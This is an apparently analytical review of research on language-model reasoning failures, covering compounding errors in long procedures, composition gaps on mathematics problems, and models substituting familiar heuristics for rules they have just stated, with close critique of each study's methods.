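At 99% accuracy per step, the model completes 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes them 90% of the time. Solving for n gives the length at which the success rate falls to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a 50% success rate, a model can complete tasks of 69 steps if its accuracy on each step is 99%, and 693 steps if it is 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in single-step accuracy therefore lets it handle tasks ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

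Real models violate the assumptions. One mistake can make the next more likely, or the model can notice a mistake and fix it. Some steps are harder than others. Averages also mislead. If a model always completes half of its problems and always fails the other half at the first step, its success rate is 50% at any length, so no single value of p describes it.

### Procedures supplied in the prompt

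To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues supplied both the knowledge and the plan in the prompt. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the prompt gave one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

The first experiment used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of answering every turn correctly through turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99%, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

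Accuracy fell partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly, so an error in the old total did not count against it. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after a correct history but also got worse after a faulty one. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It violates the independence assumption and makes long tasks harder than early accuracy would suggest.

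Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Deleting the history also reduced the effect in models that didn't reason.

In a second experiment, models received a list of words all at once, and the researchers measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. If the formula held, GPT-5 would be about 99.99% accurate per word and Claude about 99.95%, a difference that a test of single steps would hardly detect. But a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, so this is a weaker test of sequential execution than it looks.

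Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each procedure starts from two numbers and builds new ones from earlier results. Starting from 6 and 2, for example, a solver might compute

6 + 2 = 8, 8 − 2 = 6, 6 / 2 = 3, 3 × 8 = 24, 24 − 6 = 18

and return 18. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. That is a drop of 43 percentage points, or about two thirds of the original accuracy. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to over a trillion parameters and included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, but none of the leading commercial models.

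These averages don't fit the formula. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps implies about 91% per step, which would give 0.015% over 95 steps. The actual accuracy was higher, at 20%, probably because the averages combine very different cases. Models did about 35 points better on procedures that used only addition or subtraction than on those that used only multiplication or division, and two models did badly at every length.

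The drop also has causes other than slips. The share of responses with a readable answer fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures, so missing answers could account for more than half of the lost accuracy. As procedures got longer, models also more often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. Some of the arithmetic became much harder too, because repeated multiplication produced numbers more than 190 digits long, and answers still had to match to three decimal places. The results are good evidence that these models fail at long procedures, but they don't isolate the effect of length.

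### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple drew a stronger conclusion from similar failures. They tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

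On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt did not help on the Tower of Hanoi or on Checker Jumping, where the solver must swap two rows of checkers. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models are limited in following the logical steps of a solution as well as in finding one.

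*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. The original tests included River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river without any actor being left with someone else's agent. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so models were marked wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. The reply also estimated that a full list of Tower of Hanoi moves for more than 12 or 13 disks would exceed an output limit of 64,000 tokens. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid a long answer. When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models were right almost every time, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate their accuracy precisely.

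Shojaee and colleagues then removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models already failed at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit, and Lawsen concedes this. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. So output limits can explain failures on the largest towers, but not the first wrong moves on much smaller ones.

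In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

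In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues had defended their River Crossing result by noting that their models already failed at three pairs with a boat for two, but Gemini had little difficulty with boats for two. The number of moves is evidently a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles.

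Performance can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. The table applies the compounding formula to an imaginary model that gets 99.5% of its moves right at every size.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The formula explains the general shape of the results, but not everything Shojaee and colleagues observed. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50, but with 10 disks it got past move 100 without one. If the error rate were constant, the first error would tend to come at about the same point in both. Random choice between likely tokens isn't the main cause of the failures, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when the researchers removed the randomness.

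*BeyondBench* (2025) describes one such failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and then made an illegal one. It continued with invalid moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although seven disks require 127.

Supplying the algorithm does little for a model that already knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues replied that Checker Jumping is probably less familiar and that the algorithm did not help there either, but they could only guess how familiar the models were with it. If the models did know both algorithms, both sides' results fit the same explanation, that the models could identify the procedure, as the short programs suggest, but could not execute it themselves over hundreds of moves. Sinha and colleagues also interpret the collapse this way. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether such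 execution counts as reasoning. Running the program on a computer avoids the problem but does not make the model better at carrying out the steps itself.

### Many instructions at once

Errors can also accumulate when a model has to satisfy many requirements in a single response. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain words. Programs checked every constraint, and a separate check excluded combinations that no text could satisfy.

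With eight constraints, the models satisfied 40.7% of the individual constraints but only 5.7% of the full sets. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, satisfied the full set less than half the time once there were seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Many failures were near misses. A response of 48 words fails a requirement of exactly 50, but earns a partial score of about 0.96. Across all prompts, GPT-5.5 averaged 87.2% on partial scores, satisfied 79.8% of individual constraints, and satisfied 64.2% of full sets of constraints. With each added constraint, the pass rate for constraints on a text's structure fell by about twice as large a share of its original value as the pass rate for constraints on vocabulary. The constraints whose pass rates fell most tended to be those that models often nearly satisfied,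 which suggests that the models understood them but could not keep to them throughout a response.

Vasileva found only weak correlations between failures on different constraints, and concluded that the collapse comes from constraints accumulating, not from particular ones interfering with each other. The averages alone can't confirm this. If every model satisfied each constraint with an independent probability of 40.7%, fewer than 0.1% of the sets of eight would pass. The actual rate of 5.7% is higher partly because it combines results from strong and weak models.

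Failures also seem to cluster in some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 42.1% of individual constraints and 39.4% of full sets, so it must often have passed or failed all the constraints in a set together. It put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the program graded the entire response, including any reasoning, which could break several constraints at once.

Asking models to plan before writing did not raise the number of constraints they could handle. Letting them correct their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, raised it by only one or two.

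### Testing the parts and the whole

Establishing a composition failure requires testing the parts separately, which none of these experiments did. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematics problems with a method called OracleLadder. For each problem, GPT-5.4 wrote a roadmap of intermediate questions with checkable answers, called milestones. A program graded the answers, rather than a model judge.

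In the milestone test, a model tries each milestone separately eight times and passes if it solves every milestone at least once. It also tries the full problem eight times with no help, eight times with the roadmap, and eight times with both the roadmap and the milestone answers. At each level of help, one success in eight counts as solving the problem. The roadmap leaves out the final step because it would give away the answer.

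Gaps fall into five kinds, based on the milestone test and how much help a model needs. The ranges below cover six open models: Qwen3-8B-Base, two further-trained versions of it, gpt-oss-20b, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Result | Milestone test | Help needed for the full problem | Share of 354 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved directly | either | none | 15–45% |
| Roadmap gap | passed | roadmap | 7–12% |
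| Milestone-execution gap | passed | roadmap and answers | 2–6% |
| Composition gap | passed | unsolved at every level | 33–48% |
| Missing-milestone gap | failed | roadmap, or roadmap and answers | 2–4% |
| Capability gap | failed | unsolved at every level | 6–16% |

Wang and colleagues used three controls to check that the help worked because it fitted the problem. One of the further-trained Qwen models solved 96 problems without help, 123 with the right roadmap, and 140 when it also had the right answers. In the controls, it solved 78 with a roadmap for a different problem, 96 with general advice to break the problem into steps, and 119 with the right roadmap but wrong answers.

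The right roadmap helped all six models more than either irrelevant one did. For three models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, giving right answers did not help significantly more than giving wrong ones, so most of the benefit apparently came from being given the right steps.

The composition gap was the largest of the five for every model, but the researchers chose the problems in a way that favours this result. They kept a problem only if Qwen3-8B-Base had failed it eight times in a row and solved every milestone at least once. When they tried other problem sets without requiring success on the milestones, the gap almost disappeared. Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the base model, showed it on none of 35 problems from MATH500 and one of 38 from the AIME competition. The roadmaps for these sets were longer and included milestones the model often could not solve, so nearly all its failures counted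 as capability gaps.

Roadmap length affects the label even when the problem and the model stay the same. When a second model, Inkling, rewrote the roadmaps in finer steps, gpt-oss-20b rarely passed the milestone test. In a sample of 39 problems, 12 had shown a composition gap under the original roadmaps, but none kept that label under the finer ones, and 11 became capability gaps. Whether a given level of help solved a problem was much more stable, with the same result under both versions in 83–87% of cases.

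### How much of the gap is composition

Some of the recorded failures are grading errors. GPT-5.5 reviewed each model's composition-gap problems and flagged 22–29% of them, for example because the reference answer was garbled or the grading program couldn't parse a correct response. Removing these lowers the gap to 24–37% of the 354 problems. The correction is rough, because GPT-5.5 flagged only 6 of the 20 grading errors the researchers had found by hand in the problems both reviewed.

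The remaining 24–37% is still an upper estimate of composition failure. Two of the researchers examined 100 problems that one of the further-trained Qwen models had failed at every level of help. They judged that the roadmap left out a necessary step in 50, that 26 had a grading problem, and that 18 were real composition failures. If the sample is typical, real composition failures make up about 10% of the 354 problems, compared with a recorded composition gap of 47% for the same model. When the model tried those 18 problems again, it solved 11 at least once, six of them without help.

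The researchers later retested the same 18 problems with Qwen3-8B, because the original model was no longer available, and graded the responses by hand. Given the roadmap and the milestone answers, Qwen3-8B solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. Five of the 18 problems had faulty reference answers. The retest shows that a model of that size can solve most of the problems with this help, but it does not prove that the original model could have, because Qwen3-8B is a different model.

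One of the two problems that Qwen3-8B never solved had wrong milestone answers in its roadmap. The other is the clearest example of a composition failure. The model solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it always reported an area of 5 or 65/4 instead of the correct answer, 19/4. Given the same milestone answers, gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight attempts.

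Even this example does not fully establish that the model could do every part alone, because the milestone test never covers the final step. Testing that step would mean asking for the answer to the problem. A model that fails even when given every milestone answer may be unable to combine results it understands, or it may find the last step too hard, and OracleLadder can't distinguish these two cases.

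A small trial on programming problems, where the milestones were helper functions, found no composition gap. Qwen3-8B passed the tests in 6.5% of attempts without help, 41.2% with a plan and 88.8% with working helper functions. With the functions, it solved all ten problems at least once.

### Two training runs compared

Wang and colleagues also used the method to compare two ways of training Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning. One run rewarded the model only for correct final answers, while the other also rewarded it for correct milestones.

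| | Before training | Final answers rewarded | Milestones also rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 hard MATH problems | 45.4% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Solved without help | 76 | 106 | 96 |
| Solved only with the roadmap | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| Solved only with roadmap and answers | 26 | 14 | 22 |
| Unsolved at every level | 202 | 184 | 189 |
| Composition gap | 171 | 155 | 167 |

The figures are counts out of the 354 problems, except in the first row. Both runs raised accuracy on the MATH problems by about 20 points but reduced the composition gap only slightly. Much of the improvement on the 354 problems came from problems that the model could previously solve only with help and could now solve without it.

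The comparison is weak evidence on whether rewarding milestones is a good idea, because the reward was not the only difference between the runs. The milestone run also began with training on worked solutions and generated half as many attempts. The gap in problems solved with any level of help, 170 against 165, is also small enough to be chance.

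## Familiar heuristics used in place of the stated rule

In heuristic substitution, a solver abandons the stated rule for a shortcut, as with the answer of 90% to the screening problem. This differs from the errors that build up over a long procedure, which happen while the solver is still following the rule.

### Telling a shortcut from a slip

An evaluator can test for this by naming the shortcut in advance, working out its answer to each problem, and counting how many of the model's wrong answers match it. Random slips would also produce some matches. On a question with four options, a random wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the shortcut's. A much higher match rate is evidence that the model used the shortcut. If the same responses also state the right rule, it is evidence that the model used the shortcut in place of that rule.

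When a question has two options and the shortcut leads to the wrong one, every wrong answer matches the shortcut, whatever caused it. To identify the cause, the evaluator has to change the problem and see whether the answers follow the shortcut's cue or the rule. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, did this with a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

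Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 km in seven open models and measured each one's preference for walking. In every model the preference fell with distance, although distance should make no difference because the errand requires the car. The curve had nearly the same shape as when the errand was a cup of coffee, and needing the car only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 km. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

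A model can also reach right answers through a shortcut. One that always recommends driving would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of trap questions. Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which changing one fact, such as a couch to a lamp, reverses the right choice. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the hidden constraint in every trial where it applied, but also acted as if it applied in 18% of trials where it did not. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 92% and 31%. Human raters scored 96% and 10%, but these scores are inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which pairs to keep. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones.

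These prompts do not require the model to state the rule, so they can reveal a shortcut but cannot show that the model had identified the rule. To show that as well, the model has to write down the rule before it answers.

### A rule for exploring, written out and then ignored

The clearest case comes from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which used a multi-armed bandit task. Each of several buttons gives a random reward around its own hidden average, and the player has 50 presses to get the largest total. A player who always presses the best button so far may never find a better one.

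The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each button's average:

UCB value = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the player has pressed that button, and t is the total number of presses so far. The player presses the button with the highest value. The bonus is large for buttons with few presses and infinite for unpressed buttons, so the player tries every button at least once.

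In this invented example, the player has made ten presses, so 2 ln t is about 4.61.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.68 |
| Blue | 4 | 0.70 | 1.07 | 1.77 |
| Green | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The rule chooses green. A greedy player would usually choose red, which has the highest average. In this test, however, Schmied and colleagues scored a choice as greedy if it had the highest UCB value among the buttons already tried, which here is blue. Once the model has tried every button, that choice is also the optimal one, and they scored it as optimal. Every choice they scored as greedy therefore passed over a button the model had never pressed.

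Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, was told to write down the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, compute the value of every button, and act on the results. Over 64 games of 50 presses each, its calculations were right 87% of the time (the paper's appendix gives 89%). When they were right, it chose greedily in 58% of cases and optimally in 21%.

The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64% instead, perhaps because it uses a different denominator. A caption describes the 87% as the sum of one row of a table of outcomes. If the 58% and 21% are entries in that row, they are shares of all decisions, and the greedy share among correct calculations would be 58 / 87, or 67%, which is closer to 64% but still doesn't match.

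The scoring of the calculations was also lenient. Schmied and colleagues counted a calculation as right if it gave the correct button the highest value, whatever the other values were. In the response they published, Gemma had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gave blue a value of 1.17, where the formula gives about 1.6. The error didn't affect the scoring, because Gemma correctly gave the untried buttons infinite values. But it then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed it, adding that it would explore the others later. In all the greedy cases, Gemma only had to rank an untried button first for its calculation to count as right.

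The errors pass the test for a shortcut. Of the wrong choices that followed a correct calculation, 73% were greedy, or 88% if the reported percentages are shares of all decisions. Random choices among the buttons already tried would be greedy half the time with two such buttons, and less often with more. Because the responses also contain the rule and its result, the greedy errors fully qualify as heuristic substitution.

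The same behaviour appeared when the prompt did not mention UCB. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 tried 6.5 buttons on average, and the 2B version tried four. Labelling the buttons with numbers instead of colours raised the share that the 27B model tried to almost 90%, but labels should make no difference if the model is weighing up uncertainty. The 2B model used a different shortcut. In up to 96% of cases, it repeated the most frequent action in its history, compared with 14% for the 27B model.

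When the researchers made the 27B model try every button first, it performed nearly as well as UCB. Under their scoring, greedy and optimal choices could differ only while some buttons were untried, so this change removed all such cases.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models on the bandit games by reinforcement learning, using the rewards from the buttons. Both models came closer to the reward from the best possible play. The 2B model's coverage of ten buttons rose by 12 percentage points. When an action had appeared up to ten times in a row, the share of its choices that copied the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%, though it stayed high after longer runs. A bonus for pressing an untried button raised coverage further, from 50% to 70%.

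The paper concludes that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but the researchers did not measure that directly. They had tested only the 27B model on the written rule, and they found that fine-tuning it with LoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights, was not enough to improve its decisions. They did not report giving the written-rule test to the smaller models after training. The trained models explore more, but they could have acquired a better habit without becoming more likely to follow a rule they have just written.

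*PaperGuide* (2026) ran a version of the test before and after training, with three buttons and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Before training, the model reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and acted on that reasoning in 41.6% of those. After training on a different task, reading scientific papers, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%. Random pressing would match the correct reasoning a third of the time, so the untrained model acted on its correct reasoning only slightly more often than chance. But it did badly mainly because its calculations were usually wrong, so a gap between rule and action is a poor summary of its failure.

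Early commitment to one option also appears in more recent work. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two partners for 50 rounds. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and kept to it, even when it was the worse partner. But the agents had not written out a rule, so the result shows greedy choice, not that it replaced a stated rule.

### Rules that run against habit

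Another way to make a stated rule conflict with a habit is to state an incorrect rule. *MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented misconceptions in school mathematics into programs that produce the answers a student with each misconception would give. In one test, the model must apply a misconception described in the prompt. For example, a student who believes that √(a² + b²) = a + b would evaluate √(x² + 4) at x = 3 as 5, while the correct answer is √13, or about 3.61.

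Nine open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters solved 65.7% of the problems when answering normally, but gave the student's answer only 32.3% of the time. The prompt stated the rule, so the models didn't have to recall it. Chen and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful leads them to correct misconceptions instead of acting them out. An agent faces a similar conflict when its manual differs from usual practice.

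If most of the answers that didn't match the student's were mathematically correct, the models were falling back on the usual method, which is heuristic substitution. The score counts only matches with the student's answer, so it doesn't separate those cases from misreadings of the description or miscalculations. Some descriptions also leave open where the faulty step applies. The models did better when they saw one worked mistake instead of a description and had to predict the student's next answer, scoring 56.1% on a problem of the same form and 40.5% on one of a different form. This suggests that some of the trouble was in interpreting the descriptions. The 65.7% for ordinary solving is surprisingly low for school mathematics, so some answers may have failed because of their format.

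*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) keeps the ordinary rules but picks cases where a usual default fails. It has 100 questions in 20 categories, including one about whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest of eight models, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%. On questions like the car wash, where an object has to be present, the average was 40% and GPT-4o was never right. When there are two options, accuracy that far below half suggests a shared default rather than guessing.

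Each category has only five questions, though, and Tang did not test people on them. The paper reports ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply only three runs. Every model failed the same three questions on every run, so the models may share a blind spot, or the answer key may be unreasonable.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, came closer to measuring substitution because they separated noticing an obstacle from acting on it. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot succeed but contain plenty of numbers for a calculation, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. A model judge labelled each response. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows what share of the responses that noticed the problem still carried on.

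| Model | Noticed and declined | Noticed but carried on | Carried on, % of those that noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 62% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 64% |

Wu and colleagues give a figure of 86.2% for GLM-5.1, which must use a different denominator. They also kept requests on which a strong model had failed, so the table does not show how often such failures happen in everyday use. Carrying on is not always a reasoning mistake, since a response that points out the holes in the spoon and then does the requested sum may simply be what the user asked for.

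The results of a small experiment with the car-wash question are harder to explain as politeness, because the user wants a recommendation. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside a longer prompt written for a specific application. Seven of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving. With only a short prompt that imposed a structured way of reasoning, the model mentioned the requirement and recommended driving in all 100 trials. Automatic text matching scored the responses, so the counts could be slightly off, but the model clearly had the relevant knowledge.

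### Rules that fit the examples for the wrong reason

Models can also state a shortcut openly as their rule, and often did so on ConceptARC's coloured-grid puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* describes one puzzle that requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that encoded each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example, but the colour codes were arbitrary and the rule produced the wrong grid.

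Such proxy rules often produce right answers. When working from text, o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is rough, because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. Using a proxy rule is a failure of identification, even if the model executes the rule perfectly.

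When the models saw the puzzles as images, the pattern reversed. They stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid:

| Model | Intended rule | Correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |

These models, all from 2025, could use Python tools. Here they did identify rules that they failed to execute, but there is little sign that they used a shortcut instead. They often misjudged the size of the grid in the image, which would make the output wrong whatever rule they followed.

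*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reviews two influential earlier studies that used changed problems to look for memorised patterns. Dziri and colleagues reported in 2023 that models solved multi-step problems mainly when the same calculation steps had appeared often in their training data. In 2024, the GSM-Symbolic benchmark altered the numbers in school word problems and added irrelevant clauses, which lowered performance by up to 65%. A solver that works from the relations between the quantities would ignore such clauses. Neither result shows that the models had first stated the right method, and both concern models that are long out of date.

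### Arithmetic without a single procedure

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined individual neurons, the small units whose outputs a network combines, to see what models use in place of the rule when they do sums. It found a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. One neuron, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6 and to results with a particular pattern of digits, and makes tokens such as "5" and "05" more likely. Many neurons like this together produce an answer.

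In 2025, Anthropic described a related mismatch in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. Partial heuristics can be accurate over a familiar range of numbers, and they cause errors only where they disagree with the rule.

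Both findings concern sums that a model does without writing out intermediate steps. When a model writes out a long addition column by column, it does the carrying in the text, even if heuristics produce each small sum. The findings therefore make it plausible that describing a procedure and computing an answer use different mechanisms, but they don't show that a written rule can't guide written steps.

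### The "comprehension without competence" account

Zhang makes that stronger argument. He describes how Claude Sonnet 4 asserted that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, yet correctly explained how to compare decimals, using the same two numbers as a worked example. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to how language models are built and trained. He supports the three claims in his account with tests on small Llama 2 models.

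| Claim | Evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| A token's internal representation mixes all its uses, so "9.11" never becomes purely a number | Llama 2 continued "9.11 is a" with words like "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with "number". Its representation of "10" was closer to "1" than to "9" | Whether this mixture causes the wrong comparisons |
| The layers that must produce a result cannot multiply exactly, so they store patterns | A mathematical argument, and a measurement on ten sums per operation in which internal states moved gradually towards their final form | Whether the gradual change reflects stored patterns, since an exact method spread over many layers could look the same |
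| Training to predict the next token does not connect instructions to execution | Maps of internal states in which the two form separate groups | Whether the separation stops one from influencing the other |

The first claim has the best direct evidence, but that evidence covers only the representations themselves. To test whether they contribute to the errors, one could change the representation of "9.11" and check whether the comparison changes too.

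The mathematical argument behind the second claim is sound, but it shows only that these layers cannot exactly multiply arbitrarily large numbers, which is also true of a person doing mental arithmetic. Over a limited range of whole numbers, a model can give exact answers without exact multiplication. Because it outputs tokens, its approximation only has to be close enough to select the right one.

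Zhang acknowledges that the maps behind the third claim may miss relevant structure. The claim also doesn't fit well with the strong effect instructions can have on answers. For example, a short prompt led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right recommendation 100 times out of 100. Zhang would probably reply that such a prompt is a workaround, since his account covers only models without tools or explicit reasoning scaffolds. That restriction makes the account hard to test on current models, which write long chains of thought by default. His prediction that the problem will persist at larger scales may hold for models that answer immediately but matter little for the models people use.

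### When a signal inside the model is not one it uses

Other studies test whether the right answer is present inside a model that gives the wrong one, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the model's internal activity. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used 400 patient cases, of which physicians had judged 144 to be hazardous. Their probe on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, reached 98.2% AUROC, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time. The model's written responses identified 45.1% of the hazards.

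Basu and colleagues describe the difference of 53 percentage points as a gap between what the model knows and what it does, but the two percentages measure different things, so their difference has no clear meaning. The 45.1% is also too low, because the keyword search used to identify responses that flagged a hazard missed advice written in the third person. With an improved search, the figure rose to 72.9%.

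The probe may also have been detecting a case's source rather than its danger. Physicians wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real patient messages. The physician-written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that could tell only which half a case came from would score about 83%. The study's probe did better, so it probably picked up some medical content, but it also reached 95.4% from the third of the model's 28 layers. That early in the network, differences in writing style are an obvious possible explanation for the score.

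A model may not use a signal even when a probe can read it clearly. The probe learns from labelled examples which pattern of activity goes with which label, but the model may never have learned to act on that pattern. For example, the length of a message may be easy to read from a model's activity and still have no effect on its medical advice. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes.

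Basu and colleagues pushed Qwen's activity in the direction that distinguished caught hazards from missed ones. At high strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. At a lower strength, it corrected five misses and caused five new ones, no better than a push in a random direction. Setting 20 hazard-related features to their typical level for caught hazards changed nothing. The model may not have used the signal, or these methods may not have changed the part of it that matters.

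Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, separated the two questions more cleanly. They planted an error in an early step of a chain of arithmetic problems and let models of 3 to 8 billion parameters continue. In all five set-ups, including one with a reasoning mode, probes detected the planted error with an AUROC above 98%. Among the chains with errors, though, the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model would recover or give a wrong final answer.

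This kind of evidence is therefore weaker than Gemma's bandit response, which includes both the rule and its result. A written rule may not affect the answer either, but it at least shows that the model could produce the rule when the case called for it.

### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation for which shortcut a model uses is training frequency. A nearby destination is usually a reason to walk, and a model will have seen far more such cases than exceptions. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that average accuracy across 19 scenarios rose from 70.0% with a strong misleading cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. But they did not count examples in the training data. Frequency also explains where a shortcut comes from better than it explains why the model still uses it after writing down the rule that excludes it.

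In some cases, a model may use a familiar heuristic instead of the stated rule because it has too little room to reason. One comparison in the misconception study supports this. The thinking and standard versions of Qwen3-80B solved ordinary problems about equally well (70.1% and 69.8%), but when they had to apply a described misconception, the thinking version scored 53.9% and the standard version 30.6%. Extra reasoning seems to help most when the rule is unfamiliar, although the two versions also differ in training.

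Extended thinking helped much less on *BrainBench*, where it raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about three points each. GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics questions fell by 26.7 points, but each category had only 15 answers, so the drop amounts to four answers. A short token budget does not explain Gemma's greedy choices either. Schmied and colleagues gave it 2,048 tokens per decision, eight times their usual limit, and it still chose greedily after finishing the calculation.

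*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that models may know the right policy but be unable to act randomly when the policy requires it. This could plausibly explain failures in games that reward unpredictable play. The explanation does not apply to UCB, which involves no randomness except in breaking ties.

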